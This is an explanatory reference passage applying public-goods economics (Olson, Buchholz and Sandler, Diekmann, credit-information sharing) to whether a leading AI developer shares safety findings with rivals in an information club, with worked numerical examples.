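# Unequal members in information clubs: whether the leading firm shares what it knows, and what repays it

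## What an information club is and why unequal members matter

An information club is a group of organisations that give one another information they withhold from outsiders. American banks, electricity companies and retailers warn one another of cyberattacks through such clubs, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislation to Facilitate Cybersecurity Information Sharing* (2015). The leading AI developers have one too. The member companies of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, agreed in March 2025 to exchange knowledge of model flaws, attacks and dangerous capabilities, according to the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). Below, a *finding* means any such piece of safety-relevant knowledge.

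Members rarely bring equal amounts of information. Suppose three AI developers together know of 100 serious failures in advanced models. Developer A found 80, B found ten others, and C found the remaining ten. If they pool everything they know, A shares 80 findings and gets 20 back, while B and C each share ten and get 90. B and C sell competing products, and they no longer have to pay to find any failure A explains to them, so A may have a reason to keep its findings to itself.

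A is the *leader* of this group, the member with the most findings that the others lack. B and C are *followers*, who stand to learn more than they share. If A keeps quiet, the failures stay in B's and C's products, and the damage may spread beyond their customers. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) warns that one careless AI developer could devastate the entire industry. Silence seems common. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, describes failure modes and defensive lessons as "currently learned in isolation and shared inconsistently, if at all".

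### Public goods, club goods and free-riding

Economists define a public good as one that a person can use without leaving less for others, and that the supplier cannot keep anyone from using. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* traces this definition to Paul Samuelson's work in 1954. National defence comes close to meeting both conditions. Whether a supplier can exclude people depends on the technology available. Cable, for example, let television companies shut out viewers who did not pay.

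The members of a group share a *club good* when they can shut outsiders out of it. James Buchanan founded the theory of such goods in 1965, and the usual examples are swimming pools and country clubs. Safety knowledge can be a public good or a club good, depending on what its owner does with it. A's 80 findings are a public good if A posts them on the open web, but a club good if A puts them in a database that only B and C can open.

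Locking the database keeps out strangers, but it does not make members contribute. Unless the club has a rule against it, B can *free-ride*, reading everything A deposits while depositing nothing itself. The Congressional Research Service gave free-riding as one reason why firms hold back information about cyberattacks, and noted that the American food industry's exchange for such information had shut down because too little sharing took place. Between two firms, A can stop sharing with B as soon as B stops sharing with A. In a club of six, if A stops depositing to punish one free rider, it also cuts off the four members that do contribute, so the club needs some way to suspend or expel free riders.

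A growing club crowds its swimming pool, but more members can use a finding without crowding it in the ordinary sense. A hundred engineers can repair a flaw from the same description, and the hundredth finds it as useful as the first did. But the firm that shares the finding can lose its advantage over the others. Suppose A has discovered a kind of prompt that makes chatbots disclose customers' data, has protected its own product, and is winning contracts with banks because of that protection. Once B and C make the same repair, bank customers are safer everywhere, but A has lost its selling point.

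Rivals may also use a finding to learn about the firm that made it. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, gives the example of Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that an unreleased model had identified serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. The company sent the details of unpatched flaws through confidential channels, but competitors still learned from the announcement that Anthropic had a model able to find them.

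### Discovering and passing on

A developer decides how much to spend on looking for failures and, when it finds one, whether to tell anyone. These two decisions are easy to confuse, perhaps because much of the theory of public goods developed around contributions like soldiers and taxes. When a country pays for another division in an alliance's army, it also protects its allies, whereas a developer that pays to find a flaw protects only itself until it tells others.

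Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, separated security spending from information sharing in a model of two firms that face hackers. Each firm chooses how much to spend on security, and a separate number between 0 and 1 represents the portion of its security information that it passes to the other. When an outside authority compels the firms to share, each spends less than it would alone, because its partner's spending now helps protect it too. Security may rise or fall as a result, depending on how well one firm's spending can substitute for the other's, but any given level of security costs less to reach. When the firms are free to choose, each is tempted to break the agreement by passing on less information while still receiving its partner's.

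A member can therefore free-ride by putting little effort into gathering information, or by gathering plenty and not sharing it. A rule that requires sharing may lead members to gather less.

A has already spent the money it took to find 80 failures, so that cost should not affect its decision to tell B and C. The cost of preparing the information for others does matter, but it can be small. In 2015 the Congressional Research Service estimated that sharing information about cyberattacks, including the fee to join a specialised organisation, would probably cost a firm less than $100,000. One survey at the time put the average cost of a cybercrime incident at $12.7 million. A also loses its head start when it shares, and cannot get it back. If A expects to have to give away whatever it finds next year, it may well put less effort into looking.

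### Three ways of being large

The "largest" member of a club may be the one with the most resources, such as revenue, staff or computing power. It may be the one with the greatest stake, which would lose most if the common effort failed. Or it may be the one with the most knowledge that the others lack.

In a military alliance, resources and stake tend to go together, because a rich country has more to defend. Among AI developers, the most resources, the largest stake and the most knowledge could each belong to a different firm. A technology conglomerate might have the most money. A company that sells only AI might have the most to lose, relative to its size, from an accident that turned the public against the technology. A smaller developer with an unusually good testing team might have the most findings. The leader, as defined above, is the firm with the most knowledge that the others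 lack, so a developer with 80 findings that everybody already has is not a leader.

This makes it risky to apply evidence from one setting to another. If we proved that the richest ally pays the most, we would learn something about resources and stake, but little about whether the best-informed firm shares what it knows.

### How contributions combine

How much one member's contribution matters also depends on how the contributions combine. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) distinguishes three rules. Under *summation*, the level of the common good is the total of all contributions. Under the *best-shot* rule it equals the single best contribution, and under the *weakest-link* rule the worst. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, illustrates the rules with a city under attack. The strength of a wall may depend on the combined work of all its builders (summation)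 or, if the wall is uneven, on its height at the lowest point (weakest-link). If the city has several walls, one behind another, only the highest matters (best-shot).

The table applies the rules to three developers with safety efforts of 9, 3 and 3 on a common scale, then raises the strongest developer's effort from 9 to 10.

| Rule | Level of the good | Efforts of 9, 3 and 3 | Efforts of 10, 3 and 3 | Example in AI safety |
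|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summation | x₁ + x₂ + x₃ | 15 | 16 | A common library of attack prompts, to which each developer adds ones the others lack |
| Best-shot | max(x₁, x₂, x₃) | 9 | 10 | A test that detects hidden dangerous behaviour, where everyone can use the best one available |
| Weakest-link | min(x₁, x₂, x₃) | 3 | 3 | Keeping help with weapons away from criminals, who will turn to the least protected model |

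Hirshleifer showed that voluntary contributors provide less than would be best for the group under summation, and that this shortfall is smaller under the weakest-link rule and larger under the best-shot rule. The intuition is that nobody can rely on others to make up for their own low effort when the lowest effort decides the outcome, but anyone can when a single good effort is enough.

In Varian's two-member model under summation, the member with the higher ratio of benefit to cost does all the work and the other free-rides. The member who does the work is therefore not always the one who is best at it. Suppose one developer values success at 10 and has a cost of 2 per unit of effort, a ratio of 5, while another values success at 4 and has a cost of 1, a ratio of 4. The second could do the work at half the cost, but the first does all of it because its larger stake outweighs its higher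 cost.

Safety among AI developers probably follows a mix of these rules. Discovering a flaw looks like a best-shot good, since one developer's discovery could serve all of them. Protecting the public from the flaw looks more like a weakest-link good. Until A shares what it knows, the public has only the protection that the worst contribution gives, however good A's is. In the table, the weakest link stays at 3 if A moves from 9 to 10, but telling B and C how to get from 3 to 6 would double it.

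### The leader's ledger

Whether A will tell them comes down to what it gains and loses by doing so. A joins the club and shares if

L + S + P > D + K

where A measures each term against what would happen if it stayed out:

- *L* is learning, the value to A of the findings it receives from the others.
- *S* is the gain from safer rivals. It includes a smaller chance of an accident that would discredit the whole industry, as the Three Mile Island reactor accident of 1979 did for nuclear power. It can also be negative. Gordon and colleagues point out that a firm whose profits rise when a competitor suffers a breach has, for that reason alone, some incentive not to help prevent one.
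- *P* is payment, meaning anything that repays A for sharing: money, earlier or fuller access to information, votes, control over the club's rules, or official favour.
- *D* is competitive loss, what A loses when a rival uses the information A handed over. The Frontier Model Forum itself warns that sharing quickly loses its value if participants fear a competitive disadvantage.
- *K* is the cost of preparing the information: checking the finding, removing details that would help an attacker, and paying for legal advice. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that the mere possibility of antitrust action, under the laws against collusion between competitors, may deter AI developers from working together on safety.

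This *leader's ledger* organizes the argument in this reference and is not an established theorem. The closest published counterpart is Ding's model of a laboratory that must decide whether to warn the public of a danger. The laboratory gains its own benefit from a lower risk of accident (S) and any outside reward (P). It bears the cost of preparing the warning (K) and the loss it suffers if a rival responds by speeding up its research, multiplied by the probability of that response (D). There is no L, because the warning brings no information in return.

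In Ding's numerical illustration, a benefit of 0.75 and a reward of 3.25 add up to a gain of 4, and the rival speeds up after 61 per cent of warnings. A laboratory with a lead to protect loses 3 when that happens, so its gain falls to about 2.2 on average. A laboratory without a lead loses only 1, so it keeps about 3.4. Preparation reduces the gain further. If it does so by 3, the laboratory without the lead issues the warning and the one with the lead stays silent, even though both have the same evidence of the danger. "Lead" in this model means progress in research rather than a stock of findings, so the result applies to A only to the extent that progress and findings go together.

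To continue the example of the three developers with invented figures, suppose each new finding is worth $100,000 to whoever receives it. A would receive 20 findings, so its L is $2 million. If its S is $5 million, its D $9 million and its K $1 million, then without payment A gains $7 million (L + S) and loses $10 million (D + K), so it stays out. B would receive 90 findings, worth $9 million, and has little to give away. If its S and D are $1 million each and its K is $500,000, B comes out $8.5 million ahead. But 80 of those 90 findings are A's. If A stays out, B receives only C's ten findings, worth $1 million. B could therefore pay A $3 million to cover its net loss and still be much better off than without A, if the two could agree on a price and on what A must deliver for it.

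The inequality assumes that A must share its own information to receive what other members know. If the club lets members listen without sharing, A gets its $2 million of learning either way, so L drops out of the comparison and the payment needed to make A share rises from $3 million to $5 million. A reciprocity rule puts L back, though L is small for a leader.

There are four main views of the leader's decision, and they differ over the size of these terms:

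- The largest member carries the group, a view that Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, applied to NATO: S is so great for the member with the most at stake that it exceeds D + K by itself, even if the smaller members give little in return.
- The best-informed member withholds: the firm with the most to tell has the smallest L and the largest D, and so it stays out.
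- The leader gains enough to share without payment: L + S exceeds D + K with P at zero, because followers know more of use to the leader, and can do less harm with what it tells them, than the simple count of findings suggests.
- The leader must be paid in money, access or control: L + S falls short of D + K, and only a sufficient P makes up the difference.

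## The view that the largest member carries the group

The idea that a group's largest member carries the rest comes from the economist Mancur Olson. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Olson (1965) argued that members of a large group usually will not act on a common interest, because each enjoys the result whether or not it contributes. Social scientists of his time generally assumed that they would. In a small group, one member may gain so much from the common good that it provides the good alone, which leaves the others no reason to contribute. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small, meaning only that the large member's burden is out of proportion to its share of the benefit. He regretted the word's moral overtones.

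### When one member will pay for everyone

Olson illustrated the argument with property owners who lobby for a tax rebate. If they succeed, the whole group gains an amount V, and each owner receives a fraction F of it. The fraction is large for an owner of vast estates and small for the owner of a cottage. If lobbying costs C, an owner who pays for all of it gains F × V − C, which is positive when

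F > C / V

A member will therefore provide the good alone if its share of the group's gain exceeds the cost divided by that gain.

Suppose three AI developers want a test that detects a dangerous kind of behaviour in their models, and whoever builds the test has to publish it. The test is worth $100 million to the three together and costs $30 million, so the ratio of cost to value, C / V, is 0.3. The largest developer would receive half of that value and the other two a quarter each. Only the largest has a share above 0.3, so it builds the test.

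| Developer | Share of the gain (F) | Benefit ($ million) | Payment ($ million) | Net gain ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 0.50 | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Small | 0.25 | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| Small | 0.25 | 25 | 0 | 25 |

The developer that benefits most from the test has the smallest net gain. It still builds the test because a net gain of $20 million is better than none. "Large" here refers to the developer's stake in the test, regardless of its revenue.

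Inequality can help a group act. If the test cost $40 million, none of three equal developers that each valued it at $33 million would build it alone. The large developer in the unequal group would still build it and net $10 million. Olson therefore expected unequal groups to be more likely to obtain a common good than equal groups with the same number of members.

Olson called a group *privileged* if at least one member gains enough from the common good to provide it alone. In an *intermediate* group, nobody gains that much, but the members are few enough to notice who contributes. They may obtain the good if they agree on how to share the work. A *latent* group is so large that nobody notices whether any one member contributes, and its members will not act unless someone compels them or offers a reward only to those who contribute.

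The leading AI developers are too few to be a latent group. Whether they are a privileged group depends on what they want. The three developers in the example are privileged if the test costs $30 million, but not if it costs $60 million, because the large developer would then lose $10 million by building it alone.

### How much the largest member provides

The large developer also has to decide how much of the good to pay for. On Olson's account, it keeps paying for more until its share of the group's extra gain no longer covers the extra cost. Suppose the developers could build up to four tests at $30 million each, with each test less useful than the one before.

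| Test | Gain to the group ($ million) | Large developer's half | Each small developer's quarter | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50 | 25 | 30 |
| 2 | 80 | 40 | 20 | 30 |
| 3 | 36 | 18 | 9 | 30 |
| 4 | 20 | 10 | 5 | 30 |

The large developer builds only two tests, because a third would cost it $30 million and bring it only $18 million. But the third test would be worth $36 million to the three developers combined, so the group ends up with one test too few. Even when one member is willing to pay, a group tends to get less of the common good than would be best for it.

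At $24 million per test, a small developer on its own would build the first test, which is worth $25 million to it. In the group, it already has the large developer's two tests for free, and a third is worth only $9 million to it, so it builds nothing. This is why Olson thought that nobody else has reason to add to the good once the member with the largest stake has bought what it wants.

Olson also stated that voluntary contributors will reach the best amount only if they share the cost of each additional unit in the same proportion as they share its benefit. If the three developers divide the $30 million cost of the third test this way, the large one pays $15 million for a benefit of $18 million, and each small one pays $7.5 million for a benefit of $9 million, so all three agree to build it. If they split the cost equally, each small developer would pay $10 million for a benefit of $9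 million, and would refuse. The proportional rule also keeps them from building too many tests, since all three would lose money on the fourth.

The condition applies only to additional units. The large developer could keep paying for the first two tests by itself and share the cost of only the third. The group would then have the right number of tests, but the large developer would pay $75 million of the $90 million bill and get half of the benefit.

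The large developer might be able to make the others pay more by threatening to build less. Olson thought that small members would not believe such a threat, because the large member has the most to lose by carrying it out. In the example with a single test, the large developer would lose a benefit of $50 million and each small developer would lose $25 million. But the large developer would also save $30 million, so its net loss would be $20 million, which is less than each small developer's.

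The threat is still empty, because the large developer is $20 million better off with the test than without it, and the others know this. A threat not to build the second of the four tests would be easier to believe, since carrying it out would cost the large developer $10 million and each small one $20 million. Olson added that bargaining may not be worth the trouble for a large member, because a small member will never pay more than its own small benefit.

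In the argument so far, the small developers contribute nothing unless the group makes an agreement. Olson considered this too extreme, and credited the economist Richard Zeckhauser with drawing his attention to the effects of income. A member that has spent heavily on the common good has less money left for everything else, so it becomes more reluctant to spend more on the good. A member that receives the good for free is in effect richer, and may spend some of that gain on more of the good. In his dictionary entry *collective action* (2008), Olson maintained that the burden tends to fall disproportionately on the large members despite these effects.

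### Richer, keener or more productive

Members of a group can differ in more than their stake. Buchholz and Sandler (2016), in *Olson's exploitation hypothesis in a public good economy*, showed that Olson's argument has three versions. If members differ only in income, the richer ones contribute more. If they differ only in how much they want the common good, those who want it more contribute more. If they differ only in how much of the good they can produce with a given amount of money, the more productive ones contribute more.

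In their numerical examples, three members each divide an income between private consumption, x, and spending on the common good. A member's productivity, a, is the amount of the good that it produces per unit of spending. The level of the good, G, is the total that all three produce. A member's well-being is

x × G^α

where α measures how strongly it wants the common good. Each member chooses its spending by taking what the others spend as given. A member that contributes goes on spending until its private consumption has fallen to G / (aα). If its whole income is less than that, it spends nothing on the common good.

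Suppose three members have incomes of 1, 2 and 3, and a and α are 1 for everyone. A contributor's private consumption then equals G. If only the two richer members contribute, their combined income of 5 must cover private consumption of G each, plus the common good, so 3G = 5 and G = 5/3. The richest member spends 3 − 5/3 = 4/3 on the good, and the middle member spends 2 − 5/3 = 1/3. The poorest member spends nothing because its income of 1 is less than 5/3.

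The income effects that Zeckhauser pointed out are visible here, since the middle member pays a fifth of the total rather than leaving it all to the richest. Even so, the richest gives up 44 per cent of its income and the middle member only 17 per cent. They end up equally well off, because both have 5/3 left for private consumption and enjoy the same common good. The poorest member pays nothing but is worse off than either, so a member can carry a disproportionate burden and still do better than one that benefits without paying.

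The table gives this example and four others from the same paper, with the figures for the three members in order.

| What differs | Income | Strength of preference (α) | Productivity (a) | Spending on the common good | Level of the good (G) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 1/3, 4/3 | 5/3 |
| Preference | 1, 1, 1 | 1/2, 3/4, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 1/5, 2/5 | 3/5 |
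| Productivity | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1/4, 1/3, 1/2 | 0, 1/6, 4/9 | 5/18 |
| Income, with preference running the other way | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 1/3, 1/6 | 1, 1, 1 | 2/5, 1/5, 0 | 3/5 |
| Income, with productivity running the other way | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1/3, 1/6 | 4/9, 1/3, 0 | 5/9 |

(In the last row, Buchholz and Sandler print 1/6 for the middle member's spending. But they also give its private consumption as 5/3 out of an income of 2, which leaves 1/3.)

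A member may be keen to contribute to the common good because doing so also brings a private benefit. Buchholz and Sandler give the example of a country that cuts its carbon emissions and gets cleaner local air. A developer that looks for failures in its own models is in a similar position, because it can repair its own product whatever the others do.

The productivity version most closely fits a firm that is unusually good at finding failures. Suppose three developers have equal budgets and equal interest in safety, but their testing teams differ in skill. If their productivities are 1/4, 1/3 and 1/2, one unit of the common good costs them 4, 3 and 2 respectively. The most skilled developer spends 4/9 of its budget and produces four-fifths of the good. The least skilled spends nothing and enjoys the same level of safety.

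Among developers that are otherwise equal, the most productive one ends up worst off, which Buchholz and Sandler call the "curse of being more productive". It still gains from being in the group. Alone, it would spend half its budget to reach a level of 1/4, but in the group it spends slightly less and reaches 5/18. The model takes each member's productivity as fixed. In practice, a developer that expected its skill to bring it mostly extra work might spend less on building a good testing team.

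In the last two rows of the table, the poorest member spends the most on the common good and the richest spends nothing. In the final row, the richest member has three times the poorest's income but would have to pay six times as much for each unit of the good. If AI developers resemble this case, a small company with an excellent testing team could end up doing the work while a technology conglomerate contributes nothing. Olson's claim would then hold if developers were ranked by skill, but not if they were ranked by revenue.

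### When one volunteer is enough

In these examples, the members' contributions add up, but with a best-shot good only the best contribution counts, so a second developer that builds the same test wastes its money. If several members would each be willing to build the test alone, each may wait for another to do it. Olson recognised that a privileged group could fail in this way, but thought it unlikely that all its members would make the same mistake permanently.

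*Cooperation in an Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game* (Diekmann, 1993) analysed this kind of waiting. In a *volunteer's dilemma*, every player receives U if at least one player volunteers, and each volunteer loses K, which is smaller than U. If nobody volunteers, they all get nothing.

The first case is a group of identical developers, each with a benefit of 100 and a cost of 50. They cannot talk to one another, and nothing makes any of them the natural volunteer, so each in effect volunteers at random. A developer is willing to leave the matter to chance only if waiting is as good on average as volunteering, which happens when the probability that all the others hold back equals the ratio of cost to benefit, K / U, or one half. With two developers, each holds back half of the time, and the chance that nobody volunteers is 25 per cent. With five, each holds back 84 per cent of the time,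 and that chance rises to 42 per cent. Psychologists have observed the same tendency among bystanders at emergencies and call it the diffusion of responsibility.

Diekmann was mainly interested in unequal players. Suppose A can build the test at a cost of 10 and B at a cost of 50, while both still value it at 100. In two stable outcomes, exactly one of them volunteers. In a third, both choose at random. A will choose at random only if B volunteers 90 per cent of the time, because waiting then brings A 90 on average, the same as volunteering. B will do so only if A volunteers 50 per cent of the time. In this third outcome, the developer that could build the test for a fifth of the cost is therefore less likely to build it. In Diekmann's illustration, one swimmer and two non-swimmers see somebody drowning, and the non-swimmers are expected to jump in.

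Diekmann doubted that people would behave like this. The economist Thomas Schelling had argued that people who cannot communicate often coordinate on whichever outcome stands out, and here A stands out because it has the lower cost. The game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten developed a formal method for choosing between stable outcomes, which gives the same answer.

For two players, the method compares the outcomes by what each player would lose if only that player switched. If A volunteers, A would lose 90 by stopping, and B would lose 50 by volunteering too. If B volunteers, B would lose 50 by stopping, but A would lose only 10 by volunteering too. The players have more reason to stick to the outcome in which A volunteers, so game theorists call it *risk dominant*.

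When A reliably volunteers, A nets 90 and B gets the full 100. Diekmann described the strong player here as "exploited", much as Olson had described the large member. But A also expects to net 90 when both players choose at random, while B expects only 50. So B gains 50 from A's reliability at no loss to A.

Diekmann's experiment supported this prediction for pairs. With costs of 10 and 50, only 5 per cent of players in A's position did not volunteer, compared with 81 per cent of those in B's. The results for groups of five were ambiguous. *Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game* (Kawagoe, Matsubae and colleagues, 2019) re-examined the question with a new analysis and experiment. An earlier version of the paper reported that the player with the lowest cost does not necessarily volunteer, even when the outcome in which that player volunteers is risk dominant.

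Players can coordinate on the strongest among them only if they know who that is. *Heterogeneous groups overcome the diffusion of responsibility problem in social norm enforcement* suggests that bystanders sometimes avoid waiting for one another because they can see who could step in most easily or who would gain most from it. For example, one swimmer at a beach may be wearing a lifeguard's shirt. AI developers may have no such sign, because much of what they know about testing is unpublished. Two developers could each believe that the other has the better team and is already working on the problem.

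### What the argument depends on

Olson's argument assumes that each member decides independently, taking the others' contributions as given. The result can change if the largest member can commit first. In the example with incomes of 1, 2 and 3, suppose the richest member announces a contribution that it cannot later increase. The middle member makes up half of any cut in that contribution, so the richest member does best by contributing 1/2 instead of 4/3. The middle member then raises its contribution from 1/3 to 3/4, and the level of the common good falls from 5/3 to 5/4.

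The richest member now contributes less than a member with two-thirds of its income. It has in effect made its threat to cut back credible by carrying it out before the others decide. A large AI developer might do something similar by fixing a small testing budget for the year and telling its rivals. This would work only if the rivals cared enough about the common good to fill part of the gap.

The argument also needs a good that one member can supply on behalf of the others, which rules out weakest-link goods.

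Group size matters less here than Olson's formula might seem to imply. Olson stressed that each member's fraction F shrinks as a group grows, but the group's total gain V also grows when newcomers can use the good without leaving less for the others. If a fourth developer joins the three in the first example and also values the test at $25 million, V rises from 100 to 125. The large developer's share falls from 0.5 to 0.4, but C / V falls from 0.3 to 0.24. The large developer still gains $50 million, so it still builds the test. Newcomers would reduce its willingness to pay only if they made the good less valuable to it, for instance by using it to compete.

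Olson distinguished *inclusive* groups, which welcome newcomers because more members can share the cost, from *exclusive* groups, whose members would like one another to leave. Firms that lobby for a lower tax form an inclusive group. The same firms form an exclusive group when they try to keep prices high, because each sale one firm makes at the high price is a sale another cannot make. Olson's argument that large members carry small ones fits inclusive groups best. AI developers that share safety findings form a group with features of both, since they want to avoid an accident that would discredit the industry but compete for the same customers.

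The argument is hard to apply to an information club, mainly because a member can keep a finding to itself. In Olson's theory, a member that provides a common good "cannot exclude the others in the group from the benefits". The owner of the vast estates cannot win a general tax rebate and keep it from the cottagers. Some of an AI developer's safety work is like this. If a developer prevents an accident in its own product that would have turned the public against AI, its rivals benefit even if they never hear about it. But a developer that discovers a failure can repair its own model without telling anyone.

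Suppose, for example, that A can find a certain failure for $30 million. If all three developers acted on the finding, it would be worth $50 million to A, with $44 million coming from repairing A's own product and $6 million from the lower risk of an accident at B or C. It would be worth $25 million each to B and C. If A had to publish whatever it found, A would pay and the other two would benefit for free, as in the first example.

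In a club where A can stay silent, A still looks for the failure, because $44 million is more than $30 million. Once A has repaired its own product, only the remaining $6 million depends on telling the others. This is S in the leader's ledger, the gain from safer rivals. If sharing would cost A $10 million in preparation and competitive losses, and B and C offer nothing in return, A keeps the finding to itself. B and C then each miss a benefit of $25 million, so they are not exploiting A.

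## The view that the best-informed member withholds

Banks face A's choice when they decide whether to tell one another about their borrowers. A bank that has lent to a shop for ten years knows how reliably the owner repays, and its competitors do not. Jappelli and Pagano (2000) pointed out in the survey *Information Sharing in Credit Markets* that lenders that pool this knowledge hand "a potentially valuable asset to their competitors". A bank that knows more than the others gives away more by sharing.

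### What a bank earns from knowing its borrowers

Suppose that half of the businesses in a town always repay their loans, while each of the others has a one-in-five chance of failing and repaying nothing. A bank pays 8 per cent for the money it lends. To break even, it must charge a safe business 8 per cent and a risky one 35 per cent, because 0.8 × 1.35 = 1.08. A bank that cannot tell the two types apart, and lends to equal numbers of each, is repaid nine times in ten. It must charge everyone 20 per cent, because 0.9 × 1.20 = 1.08.

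A bank that knows which businesses are safe can therefore charge them just under 20 per cent without losing them. It earns almost 12 percentage points more than it needs to break even. This extra profit is an *information rent*, which a firm earns only because it knows something its competitors do not. If the bank told other banks which businesses were safe, they would compete for those customers until the rate fell to 8 per cent.

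The uninformed bank may not be able to lend at 20 per cent. The informed bank will undercut it for the safe businesses and leave it the risky ones, on which it needs 35 per cent. Economists call this problem *adverse selection*. *Adverse Selection as a Barrier to Entry in the Banking Industry* (Dell'Ariccia, Friedman and Marquez, 1999) showed that it can close a market to newcomers, who cannot distinguish a new borrower from one that another bank has already rejected. In the paper's model, two established banks compete on interest rates, and there is no stable outcome in which a third bank enters. *Competition, Adverse Selection, and Information Dispersion in the Banking Industry* (Marquez, 2002) suggests that the barrier should be lower where borrowers change often or the newcomer has special expertise.

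Sharing looks more attractive to a bank that wants to expand. An earlier paper also titled *Information Sharing in Credit Markets* (Pagano and Jappelli, 1993) models banks that each know the borrowers in their own area but nothing about people who have just moved there. The bank in the area they left does know them, so if the two banks exchange records, each can identify its creditworthy newcomers. Banks have more reason to share when people move often, and less when banks fear that new competitors will enter the market.

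Liberti, Sturgess and Sutherland (2021) drew a single trade-off from these theories in *How Voluntary Information Sharing Systems Form*. Sharing weakens a lender's advantage in its home markets but helps it overcome adverse selection in new ones. The lender most likely to stay out should therefore be one with a profitable home market to defend and no plans to expand, though only field evidence can show whether lenders behave this way.

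An AI developer's findings are about models rather than customers, so its rent comes from selling a product with fewer failures than its rivals'. But the distinction between old and new markets still applies. Suppose A sells most of the chatbots that banks use and wants to start selling to hospitals, where B is established. A has good reason to hide what it knows about failures in banking, but would like to learn what B knows about failures in medicine.

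A bank can sometimes gain by giving up its information rents. Jappelli and Pagano describe a model in which borrowers expect their bank to overcharge them later, so they put less effort into their businesses and default more often. A bank in this position may gain by committing to share its information. *Role and Effects of Credit Information Sharing* (Jappelli and Pagano, 2005) discusses another model, in which banks compete fiercely for new customers because they expect to earn rents from them later. Sharing removes those future rents, which softens the competition. This argument is weaker for a bank that already has its customers.

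A bank may also gain from its rivals' ignorance. In the model in *Information Sharing Among Banks About Borrowers* (Major, 2013), a short-sighted bank with many bad borrowers may prefer that no bank shares information, because those borrowers will go on to default at its competitors. S is then negative in the leader's ledger. A bank that takes a longer view prefers to share information about bad borrowers if there are many of them, and about all borrowers if there are few bad ones.

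### Three developers with 80, 15 and 5 findings

Suppose A, B and C hold 80, 15 and 5 findings, with none in common. Each finding is worth 1 to a developer that learns it, and its owner loses 0.3 for every rival that receives it. *A Coopetitive-Compatible Data Generation Framework for Cross-silo Federated Learning* (2025) bases a firm's loss on what its rivals earn from its contribution and how intensely they compete with it, rated from 0 to 1. On that measure, the loss of 0.3 here corresponds to an intensity of 0.3, because a rival earns 1 from each finding.

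The club requires its members to share everything they know. Credit bureaus, the clubs through which lenders exchange borrowers' records, have similar rules. Jappelli and Pagano explain that each lender would like to use the others' data without disclosing its own, so the bureaus threaten to fine or expel members that don't contribute. To isolate the effect of competition, the example sets payment, the cost of preparation and the gain from safer rivals to zero.

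| Developer | Findings held | Findings learned | Findings given, counted once per rival | Competitive loss | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 20 | 160 | 48 | −28 |
| B | 15 | 85 | 30 | 9 | 76 |
| C | 5 | 95 | 10 | 3 | 92 |

The three developers together would gain 140, but A would lose 28, so it stays out unless it receives some payment. B and C can still share with each other. B then learns 5 findings and loses 4.5, for a net gain of 0.5, while C learns 15 and loses 1.5, for a net gain of 13.5. Their combined gain is 14, a tenth of what all three would gain together.

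In Olson's example of the test, inequality helped the group because the large developer had enough at stake to pay for everything. Here inequality hurts the group. If the same 100 findings were spread equally, each developer would learn roughly 67 and lose 20. All three would join and together gain the 140 that the unequal club fails to achieve.

More generally, suppose a club has n members and each finding costs its owner c for every rival that receives it. If f is the fraction of all findings that a member holds, it joins only if

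f < 1 / (1 + c(n − 1))

With three members and a cost of 0.3, the limit is 62.5 per cent, well below A's 80 per cent. With six members it falls to 40 per cent. Each new member costs A another 24 (80 × 0.3), so A would welcome only one that brought more than 24 new findings.

### What happens when the cost or the overlap changes

The table shows what each developer would gain if all three joined, and who stays in the club once A and B can leave.

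| Cost per finding and rival | A | B | C | Total if all join | Who stays | Value the club creates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 | 82 | 94 | 180 | A, B and C | 180 |
| 0.3 | −28 | 76 | 92 | 140 | B and C | 14 |
| 0.4 | −44 | 73 | 91 | 120 | Nobody | 0 |

A joins only if the cost is below 0.125, because it learns 20 findings and gives away 160. But the three developers together would gain from sharing at any cost below 1, so between 0.125 and 1 A refuses to join a club that would be worth having.

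At a cost of 0.4, B leaves if A does. B would gain 73 if A stayed, but once A is gone, B is the best-informed member left and would learn 5 findings at a cost of 6. C would like to continue but has nobody to share with.

The loss of 0.3 leaves out anything A gains when its rivals become safer. If A gained 0.175 each time a rival received one of its findings, it would break even. The argument that the leader withholds therefore depends on the difference between the competitive loss and the gain from safety, and nobody has measured either for AI developers.

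Overlap can make A more or less likely to join. If A loses 0.3 for each rival that learns one of its findings, and it has two rivals, it joins only if it learns more than 0.6 findings for each one that it alone holds. In the original example it learns only 0.25. If B and C had already discovered 50 of A's 80 findings, A would have only 30 left to share. It would lose 18 by sharing them but still learn 20, so it would join.

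If 10 of B's 15 findings were among A's 80, A would learn only 10 new findings. It would lose nothing by sharing the duplicates, because C could get them from B anyway, but it would lose 42 by sharing the other 70. Its net loss would grow from 28 to 32. A leader is therefore more willing to share when its rivals have nearly caught up than when they know only a little of what it knows.

A's and B's knowledge may also come to overlap over time. A bank's knowledge of a borrower can remain useful for years, but if B is likely to discover most of A's findings within a few months, withholding them protects A's advantage only for those months. A then loses less by sharing the findings, and B also gains less from receiving them early.

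### Large and small holders of data

The example treats every finding as equally valuable to every firm. But in many kinds of machine learning, a firm with a lot of data gains less from extra data than a firm with little does. Researchers have studied how this affects sharing between unequal firms.

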